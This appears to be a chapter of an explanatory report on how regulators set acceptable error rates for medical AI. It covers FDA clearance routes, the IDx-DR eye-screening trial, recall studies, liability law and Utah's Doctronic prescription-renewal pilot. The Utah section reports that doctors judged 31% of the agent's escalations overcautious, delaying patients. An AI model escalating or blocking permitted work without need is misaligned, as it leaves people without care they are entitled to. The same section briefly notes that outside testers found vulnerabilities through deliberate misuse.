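Most class II devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The FDA asks whether the new device is as good as the old one, which may itself have reached the market by the same kind of comparison. A chain of clearances can therefore lead back to a device that nobody tested in a clinical trial.

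De Novo classification is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. The FDA weighs the device's benefits against its risks. If it grants the request, it writes "special controls", which are requirements for every device of that type. Later makers can then use the new device as their predicate.

Class III devices generally need premarket approval. The maker must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, normally with clinical trials. Later changes that affect safety also need the FDA's permission. The Supreme Court, using figures from the 1980s, put the average review at 1,200 hours for a premarket approval and 20 hours for a 510(k).

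The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices by July 2025, according to TechTarget. Nearly all came through the 510(k) route, which does not require makers to test a device prospectively on people. None of the FDA's three authorisation routes has a general minimum for accuracy, so the FDA and the maker work out what accuracy is acceptable for each type of device.

### An error rate fixed in advance

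IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised through De Novo in April 2018, was the first medical AI system that could make a diagnosis without a clinician checking it. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is a leading cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes and send the pictures to a server. The software returns one of two instructions, either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). This task is much simpler than what current agents do, so an error is easier to define.

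*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reported the trial behind the decision. IDx, which makes the software, funded the trial, and the FDA advised on the design. Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Staff who had never photographed an eye received four hours of training and took two pictures of each eye. At the same visit, a certified photographer took wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the retina's thickness. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded the photographer's images without seeing the software's answer. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and kept the results from IDx until the end.

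Beforehand, the researchers set thresholds of 85% for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the software flags) and 82.5% for specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). A single accuracy figure would have been a poor substitute, because software that told every participant they were healthy would have been right about 76% of the time without finding any disease.

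Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software flagged 173 of them (a sensitivity of 87.4%). It cleared 556 of the other 621 (a specificity of 89.5%). Partway through, the trial began recruiting people with high blood sugar to find more cases. After adjustment for this change, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%.

The 85% threshold was less demanding than it looks, because to succeed the trial had to rule out, with statistical confidence, a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below 85%. If it is 87.2%, a trial would need about 2,300 people with the disease, and so more than 9,000 participants, to have a good chance of proving that it exceeds 85%.

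### The same rates in a clinic of 1,000

Of the participants the trial recruited without regard to blood sugar, 19% had more than mild retinopathy. The table assumes a clinic with usable pictures of 1,000 patients with diabetes, 200 of whom have more than mild retinopathy.

| Level of accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% | 50 | 180 |
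| Preset threshold | 85% | 82.5% | 30 | 140 |
| Trial result after adjustment | 87.2% | 90.7% | 26 | 74 |

At the trial's level of accuracy, a clinic that screens 1,000 patients refers 248, of whom 174 have the disease. It tells the other 752 to come back in a year, and 26 of those have it. If only 50 of the 1,000 had the disease, the same software would miss 6 of them and wrongly refer 88 other patients, so two in three referrals would be unnecessary. About 4% of patients in the trial never produced a usable picture, and under the label, clinics should retest or refer these patients.

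The missed cases were mostly milder ones. The software flagged 37 of the 38 participants whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. It did worse on swelling at the centre of the retina that only the thickness scan could reliably reveal, flagging 16 of 19 participants.

### Where the thresholds came from

*IDx-DR*, by the consultancy Innolitics, reproduces the FDA's summary of its decision. According to the summary, the thresholds reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements", so the size of trial that IDx could run seems to have influenced them. The summary doesn't include a calculation weighing the harm of a missed case against that of a false alarm, as the Hand formula would require.

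The summary gives more detail on why the FDA could accept missed cases. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a later screening can still find it in time. Patients should also keep seeing an eye specialist for other conditions, and the specialist may notice retinopathy that the software missed. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, which people with diabetes should have every year anyway.

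Repeat screening catches fewer missed cases than it would if each miss were independent, in which case only about 1.6% of cases would be missed twice in a row. When IDx had 24 people photographed ten times each, the software gave the same answer on every usable set of pictures for 23 of them. If it missed a patient once, it would probably miss them again a week later. A screening the next year helps mainly because the disease may have become more visible by then.

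The human baseline was also low. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining eyes directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as judged by the same grading scale. Fewer than half of people with diabetes get their recommended eye exams. Suppose half of the clinic's 200 patients with retinopathy see a specialist who catches 73% of cases. The specialists would find 73 cases, while the software would find 174. This comparison mixes results from different groups of patients and assumes that everyone at the clinic is tested with the software, but the software would still find more cases even if these figures were considerably off.

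### Later devices and a cheaper camera

The FDA's special controls for this type of device set no minimum accuracy. Makers of later devices must report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, train the staff who take the pictures, and warn users about the device's limits. Researchers have still treated the IDx-DR thresholds as a rule. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a study of a different system, describes 85% and 82.5% as cut-offs "mandated" by the FDA and bases its sample size on them.

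Updated versions of IDx-DR needed much less evidence. According to Innolitics, the FDA cleared one through 510(k) with no new clinical data. For version 2.3, cleared in 2022, the maker reran the software on data from the original trial.

The same company has since tested a version for a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 81.5% and a specificity of 82.2%. Both are below the 2018 thresholds but met the new trial's targets. The researchers argue that the cheaper version will find more disease overall if it reaches at least 7% more patients than the original, because the original's sensitivity of 87.2% is 1.07 times as high. That calculation leaves out false alarms, which would nearly double, from 74 to 142 in the clinic of 1,000.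 The new version also missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, though the researchers say none of these needed immediate treatment.

The images experts used to judge the software's errors affected its measured accuracy more than the camera did. The handheld version's per-eye sensitivity was 97.3% when experts graded the same narrow pictures the software saw, and 79.6% when they graded wider pictures and thickness scans. The original version had shown a similar drop. An almost identical version reached 97% on a laboratory set of images, then 87% in real clinics. In the clinic of 1,000, a fall from 97% to 87% would raise the number of missed cases from 6 to 26.

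### A maker that accepted liability

*Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* (Abràmoff, Mortensen and Tava, 2021) states that IDx, later renamed Digital Diagnostics, assumes liability for the performance of its AI. The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of American doctors, recommends this for autonomous systems. Abràmoff, who founded the company, argues that the developer should answer for harm when a clinic uses the device properly and for its approved purpose, while the clinic remains responsible for misuse. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the arrangement innovative but exceptional.

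The company's promise is close to the reverse of OpenAI's business terms, which made the customer responsible for checking the output. A doctor who buys a diagnosis that no doctor reviews has little reason to accept the risk that it is wrong, so the promise probably helped to sell the product. The company also had a measured error rate for one narrow use, which made the risk easier to price. Public insurance pays about $55 per exam, so a thousand exams bring in $55,000, or roughly $2,100 for each of the 26 missed cases, before the clinic takes its share. The company can keep its promise at that price only if few of the missed cases lead to successful claims.

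### Recalls of cleared devices

Few AI devices have gone through a trial like this one, and recalls are some of the best public evidence on how the others have performed. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) in 182 recall events, counting each device under each recall number. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of these events. About 43% of events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

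Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall after the researchers adjusted for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. The senior researcher, Tinglong Dai, has worked unpaid on studies with Digital Diagnostics, a company that would gain if its competitors had to run trials too. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures.

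The link between validation and recalls looks weaker in a newer study. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that makers had recalled 43 of 903 devices by August 2024, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall. Makers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one, but much of this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the risk of recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without, and the uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the gap between them.

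Hardware had a stronger association with recall. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software, so some of these recalls may have had little to do with AI. The most common problem in reports on the recalled devices was how people used them.

Neither study measures error rates. A recall can be as minor as a corrected label, and a device that misses one case in four may never face a recall if nobody compares its results with a better test.

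### Approval and the right to sue

FDA review also affects whether an injured patient can sue. The 1976 law bars states from setting requirements for a device that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, and the Supreme Court counts the duties in tort law as state requirements.

Lora Lohr sued Medtronic after a wire in her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her suit proceed. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through 510(k) after finding it equivalent to older ones, but it had never required any particular design, so a verdict against the design would not conflict with a federal requirement.

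The Court reached the opposite result in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. This catheter had premarket approval, and Medtronic could not change its design without the FDA's permission. The Court held, eight to one, that federal law preempted the claims that the catheter's design and warnings were inadequate. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, doubted that Congress had meant to take away most injured patients' means of compensation without saying so. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's requirements, for example by departing from the approved design.

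Suppose the FDA gives premarket approval to a device that misses 13% of cases. A patient whose disease it missed generally cannot argue in court that a better design would have missed only 5%, so the FDA's decision sets the tolerated rate. If the FDA had only cleared the device through 510(k), the patient could make that argument, and a jury could hold the manufacturer to a stricter standard than the FDA did.

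Almost all AI devices are in the same position as Lohr's pacemaker. The Supreme Court has not decided how the rule applies to De Novo devices such as IDx-DR. The FDA weighed IDx-DR's benefits and risks, as it would for premarket approval. But the special controls set no minimum accuracy, so a jury's finding that 87% is too low would arguably not contradict them.

### Software that needs no review

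Congress removed some software from the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Decision-support software for health professionals is exempt if it meets four conditions, which the FDA interprets in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information such as test results, records or clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment. The maker must also intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation and not rely primarily on the software.

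IDx-DR does not meet the four conditions because it analyses images. A language model that reads a patient's notes and gives a doctor a list of possible diagnoses might meet them, though none concerns how often the list is right. The doctor is supposed to catch the errors. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, a doctor who catches 90% of the errors will miss errors in 1% of all cases, while a doctor who catches half will miss them in 5%. In non-binding guidance, the FDA recommends that makers give doctors a plain description of how they validated the software, but it does not ask anyone to measure how many errors doctors catch.

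The FDA used to treat software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of several options. It relaxed this position in new guidance on 6 January 2026, which it revised later that month. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions. Software that suggests one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history can now go on sale without review. Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours still needs review, and doctors would have little time to check such a prediction.

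Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", so in practice the maker decides first whether its product qualifies. Law firms differ on how much has changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a move towards more hands-off regulation, while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the FDA softened one position but kept its overall approach. These products are still legally devices, and the FDA could start enforcing the rules again. Their makers also lack the protection that Medtronic had in *Riegel*, because the FDA has not approved the products.

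On the same day, the FDA loosened its policy on wellness products. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the agency will not focus on products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen saturation if they meet certain criteria. Some of the criteria limit the product's notifications, which may not name a disease, call a reading abnormal or recommend treatment, according to Mondaq's *FDA Relaxes Restrictions Over Wearables and AI Decision Making Tools* (2026). A day later the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) notes.

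### Generative and agentic systems

Under the January guidance, software is still a device if it makes recommendations directly to patients or is meant to replace a professional's judgment. That appears to cover an agent that renews prescriptions by itself, as in Utah's pilot. General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because the definition of a device depends on the maker's intended use. A developer that doesn't market its chatbot for diagnosis can argue that the chatbot isn't a device, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

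Agentic products have started to go through existing regulatory routes. In June 2026, UpDoc (2026), which develops what it calls "physician-grade agentic AI", announced FDA clearance for a platform that delivers care to patients in real time. "Clearance" normally refers to the 510(k) process, in which the FDA compares a product with an older device. In August, the AMA called for risk-based oversight of generative AI in medicine.

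The IDx-DR trial would be hard to use as a model for such products. IDx-DR had two possible answers, and experts could say which was right. An agent that talks with patients can make many kinds of error, from recommending a wrong dose to missing an emergency, and each kind may need its own threshold. A trial of 900 patients would also be too small to detect the rarest errors. By the rule of three, 900 conversations without a dangerous error would show only that the rate is below about 1 in 300.

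Updates are another difficulty. IDx agreed with the FDA in advance on how large a software change would require a new 510(k). A company that builds an agent on another developer's model may not control when that model changes, and an update could alter the error rate the company measured.

### Access and untested accuracy

FDA commissioner Marty Makary said in the video announcing the January guidance that the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). Gonzalez and Newberger found it unusual that the FDA made changes this large without asking for public comment.

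The case for looser rules is strong where patients would otherwise get little care. In the example above, specialists found only 73 of the clinic's 200 cases because half of the patients never saw one. Software that screened everyone would find more cases with a sensitivity of 37%, less than half of what the FDA asked of IDx-DR. Some of those patients go without screening during the years a maker spends on a trial.

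But without a trial, nobody knows whether the software's sensitivity is 87% or 30%, even if it scored 97% in the laboratory. Even software that is better than no screening can do harm if patients it wrongly clears skip an examination they would otherwise have had. The harm can also reach many patients before anyone notices. Suppose 100 clinics each screen 1,000 patients a year with software whose sensitivity is 75% instead of 87.2%. If the maker recalls it after 458 days, the median in Ren and colleagues' study, it will have missed about 3,000 more cases than the better software would.

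Dai, quoted in Optometry Times (2025), proposes that regulators either require proper human studies before a device goes on sale or grant approvals that expire unless evidence shows that the device works. Expiring approvals would let patients use a device sooner, but someone would still have to check its answers against a better test. In the IDx-DR trial, participants had consented and experts graded everyone's eyes, so the researchers knew about all 25 missed cases. A clinic using untested software has no second reading, so it may learn of a missed case only when a patient starts to lose their sight.

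## Utah's AI prescription renewals

A state can let an AI agent practise medicine by agreeing not to enforce its licensing laws. Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to ask an agent from the company Doctronic to renew their prescriptions, which the law otherwise lets only licensed professionals do. Utah did not first require a trial of renewals like the one IDx ran for its eye-screening software, and nobody set a maximum error rate.

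### What Utah agreed not to enforce

Utah runs a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a state suspends particular rules for a company and watches how its product performs. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run it. The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the agency that regulates the industry must agree to any waiver. For prescriptions, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which can discipline doctors. Earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and a tool for diagnosing dental conditions, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*.

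The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the pilot's terms. Despite the word "Draft" in its title, all three parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more, so the pilot needs an extension to continue past 24 October 2026. The Office or Doctronic can end the agreement early for any reason.

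The Division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice if the company uses the agent only for renewals and follows the agreed safety plan. Drug Topics (2026) reports that every renewal carries the name of a Doctronic doctor, even in the later phases when the agent decides alone. The Division also promises not to discipline doctors merely for being named. This protection covers only doctors who have no direct contact with the patient or another provider, so a doctor who phones a patient about a doubtful renewal loses it. That could discourage some doctors from phoning.

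Under the agreement, a patient or anyone else the agent harms can still seek any legal remedy against Doctronic. Doctronic must also protect the Office and the Division from claims over its work. In effect, Utah removed the threat of professional discipline and left lawsuits and its own power to cancel the pilot as the main legal deterrents.

### From pill bottle to pharmacy

A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs. It asks the patient whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If it finds no problem, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, marked as coming from an AI system. MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* gives the price as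 $4.

The agent can't start a new drug or change a treatment plan. It must escalate to a doctor any case that falls outside guidelines, looks clinically complex or contains conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

The agreement lists 192 drugs, from melatonin and vitamin E to antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. The state says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but this is doubtful. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposes that patients have current laboratory results on file before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, and that chlorthalidone, a diuretic, require a blood test. All four drugs were on the list when the pilot began.

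### Three phases and no pass mark

The safety plan reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; agreement with doctors; successful transmission |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Escalations by patients and by pharmacists |
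| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction; time to renewal |

The plan calls these measures "benchmarks" but gives no numerical pass mark for any of them. Doctors could agree with the agent only 80% of the time, and that alone would not breach the agreement. The plan defines the phases only by the number of patients. State officials later told the medical board that the agent must also show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase, and the Office decides what counts as consistent. The tolerated error rate is therefore whatever the officials accept after seeing the results. The IDx-DR researchers, by contrast, fixed their thresholds before the trial.

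Press reports differ from the agreement on how much doctors review. MedBound Times reports that doctors will check the first 250 prescriptions in each medication class. That would be 2,250 prescriptions across the agreement's nine classes, rather than the prescriptions of 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says doctors check 10% of cases in phase two, but the signed plan requires them to review every decision for 1,000 patients. The Office's director can amend the plan in writing, so it may have changed since it was signed.

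### The 99.2% figure

Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations in which the company's AI produced a treatment plan that matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the study convinced the founders that the system could renew prescriptions safely, and it impressed Utah's Department of Commerce. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that both founders co-wrote the study and that nobody had independently reviewed it by July 2026.

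The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. In about 90 of the 500 consultations, the AI reached a different diagnosis but a matching plan. This can happen when two illnesses have the same treatment, as many minor infections do, and it makes plans easier to match than diagnoses. Experts who reviewed the mismatched diagnoses judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of them, so agreement with one clinician is an imperfect measure of accuracy.

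Urgent care is also a different task from renewing a prescription. An urgent-care patient usually describes a new complaint, while a renewal often depends on whether something has changed that the patient doesn't know about or doesn't mention, such as falling kidney function. An AI that picks the right treatment for a sore throat may still fail to notice that a blood pressure drug no longer suits the patient.

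### Results from the first five months

Utah published results on actual renewals in May 2026, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed in 91% of cases, and the first or second doctor agreed in 97%. Doctors considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 requests.

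| Agent's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

Doctors who did not agree with a renewal usually wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and had not found the renewal to be wrong. The 22 cases therefore can't all be counted as dangerous prescriptions, though some might have been.

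The 97% figure is too favorable to the agent because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned. It counts a renewal as a success if either doctor approved it, much as pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only 596 of the 720, or 83%. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, makes a fairer comparison by reporting that doctors agreed with the agent about as often as they agreed with each other.

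A doctor and an agent can agree and both be wrong. The reviewers judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem and the agent didn't discover it, the doctor wouldn't know about it either, and the case would count as an agreement. The Office's memorandum lists what a Surescripts record may lack, including laboratory results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. To find these errors, someone would have to check the patient's full medical record or follow the patient over time.

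Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases. If it was 250 requests, the agent would have recommended 180 renewals, including about five that neither doctor would have approved. With so few cases, the true rate of such renewals could be between about 1% and 6%.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* criticised the lack of a plan for independent evaluation. The state has since started an independent evaluation, but the May figures predate it.

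*Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page for the pilot, reports that the Office knew of no serious safety incidents about three months after launch. Doctronic rated the disagreements between its agent and doctors as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers found vulnerabilities when they deliberately tried to misuse the system, though the Office judged harm to typical users unlikely. A doctor approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so this record reflects the agent and its reviewers together.

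Overcautious escalations also make patients wait for a doctor they didn't need. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. But a less cautious agent would probably also approve some of the 193 requests that doctors agreed it should escalate. The Office wrote that it was not rushing to reduce overcaution. Doctronic controls the balance between the two kinds of error, and the state can object when it sees the monthly figures.

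### What 250 or 1,000 clean cases could prove

Even if phase one had produced no dangerous renewals among its 250 patients, it would have shown only that the agent's rate of dangerous renewals is below about 1.2%, by the rule of three. No dangerous renewals among 1,000 patients in phase two would lower that limit to 0.3%.

Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that tens of thousands of Utah patients could use the system in its first year. If 20,000 patients renewed one drug each, there would be 240 dangerous renewals at a rate of 1.2% and 60 at 0.3%. The true rate could be far lower, but the pilot's first two phases are too small to show it.

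There is much less evidence for any one class of drug. If 12 of the first 250 patients took a blood thinner and all 12 renewals were safe, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 22%. A review of 250 prescriptions in each class, as MedBound Times described, would have lowered that limit to 1.2% if all were safe.

Phase three would add many more cases, but doctors would review only 5–10% of them. If the May results held, 10,000 renewals would include about 300 that neither of two doctors would have approved as they stood, and the reviewed sample would contain 15 to 30 of these. That is enough to estimate how often the agent makes such decisions, but the other 270 or more patients would receive their drugs without a doctor looking at the case.

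### The medical board asks for suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it had started, although Doctronic had promised in its application to share the results with the board.

The board argued that doctors also use refills to reassess patients. They may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or new drug interactions, or check that the medicine still works. Without that reassessment, patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, who chairs the board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. A blood thinner, for example, can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. The board also said that people with medical backgrounds should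 review such proposals first, and that financial motives had overridden patient safety.

The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), came from the heads of the Office and the Division. They said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had no financial interest in the result. They argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor reviewed every renewal. They also reminded the board that its role is advisory and that it should act through public meetings.

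The point about doctors' review is a good answer for phase one, but the later phases gradually remove that review, so the point doesn't address the board's worry about an agent that renews prescriptions alone.

The Office made a stronger case in its May memorandum, which compared the agent with the care patients actually get. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from dispensing records alone. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Researchers have associated missed medication with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, so an imperfect renewal may be safer than none.

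But the Office had no precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals, so the human baseline is unknown. It also conceded that missing medical information matters most in long-term illness, the pilot's main use. Faster renewals would prevent only some missed medication. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, attributes about 30% of it to difficulty getting a prescription, and that figure includes people who can't afford the drug.

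The Office considered requiring the agent to obtain each patient's medical record or have the patient see a Doctronic clinician by telehealth. It chose instead to recommend these steps to patients and to record why anyone declined both. For blood thinners, it proposed asking patients about bleeding before every refill, with a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a doctor's review twice a year after that. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the pilot, and the state has done so. The board failed to stop the pilot, but doctors' criticism helped narrow what the agent may do. The Office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

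Other organisations took the board's side. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported suspension in a letter to the Office. The American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone don't show that an agent can safely work without doctors, and asked for independent evidence first. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's recommendation too readily. If Doctronic's reviewers had that tendency, the 91% agreement rate would be too high.

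### Who pays for a wrong renewal

Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. At $4 a refill, a patient who renewed one drug every month would pay $24 in six months, so the cap would be $200. The state's agreement preserved the patient's right to sue but did not expressly stop Doctronic from trying to limit that right in its contract with the patient.

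In May the Office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to claims over the pilot's renewals. The state's slides for the medical board list updated terms "to clarify liability" among the pilot's improvements. In April an interviewee told Drug Topics that Doctronic had acknowledged that it and its doctors were liable for problems the AI caused. That is hard to reconcile with the terms the Office reviewed in May.

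Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that Doctronic also says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, the first of its kind. Malpractice insurance normally covers a doctor or clinic against patients' claims. Insurers have almost no past claims against AI systems on which to base a price, so the premium may be a poor guide to the real error rate. How much the policy would help an injured patient depends on its limit and exclusions, especially whether it covers renewals that no doctor saw.

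Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them. An insurer therefore has to guess both how often the agent will harm someone and whether a court will make Doctronic pay.

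### The FDA and licences for AI

Doctronic's executives consider renewals the practice of medicine, which states regulate, rather than the use of a medical device, which the FDA regulates. They would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the FDA's permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots, but the agency has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach. Utah cannot waive federal law, and its agreement with Doctronic makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. Utah decides what evidence is enough unless the FDA intervenes.

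Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something nonhuman. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he wants common standards for it, like the training and tests that doctors must complete. He also thinks Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

Utah is considering several long-term models. One would keep the AI under a doctor's supervision. Another resembles a doctor's career, with FDA-evaluated training, a "digital residency" under state monitoring and then enforcement by the licensing division. The state is also considering structured clinical trials and continuous oversight throughout a system's life.

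Lawmakers in other states, including Iowa and Idaho, have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours AI. Adam Meier, its health policy director, says resistance comes mainly from the economic fears of doctors and other health workers. Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI. The law firm Hooper Lundy says sandboxes in Arizona, Delaware and Texas may lead to interagency disputes like the one in Utah.

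Licensing the agent would not necessarily set an error rate. Doctors must pass examinations and train under supervision, but licensing boards don't routinely measure how often each doctor wrongly renews a prescription. A fault in an agent can affect everyone who uses it, not just one doctor's patients. The agent's errors should also be easier to measure, because Doctronic must log every decision it makes. A regulator could set a maximum error rate and have independent doctors check a sample of its decisions against patients' full records.

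### From renewals to first prescriptions

Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch. Utah nevertheless went further in October 2026 and approved a pilot in which Nolla Health's AI may write initial prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). Two other new pilots cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). The state announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026), whereas Doctronic's pilot had begun without any.

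An initial prescription requires a diagnosis, the task on which Doctronic's AI did worst in the urgent-care study. Nolla's system is a different product for a single, visible condition, so the 81% match may not apply to it. A first prescription can also be less risky than a renewal, since prescribing the wrong acne cream will usually do less harm than renewing a blood thinner for someone with a bleeding ulcer.

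Mello worries about "scope creep", in which a company changes or extends a system that a state has already accepted and faces less scrutiny than it did the first time. Doctronic's founders hope to add new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, and to cover some injectable medicines. When Utah prepared its slides for the medical board, it had about 40 more pilot proposals from companies, and it asked the board to help evaluate them.

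## Driverless cars and the comparison with human drivers

Utah could not tell whether Doctronic's agent was better than the doctors it replaced, because nobody knew how often doctors renew prescriptions wrongly. Human driving is much better documented. American police report about six million crashes a year, governments estimate how many miles people drive, and insurers keep records of claims. Researchers can therefore compare a driverless car's crashes per million miles with the human rate on the same streets. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States.

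Crashes are only a rough substitute for errors, because a car can run a red light without hitting anything, or be hit by another driver while waiting correctly at one.

### Matching the miles

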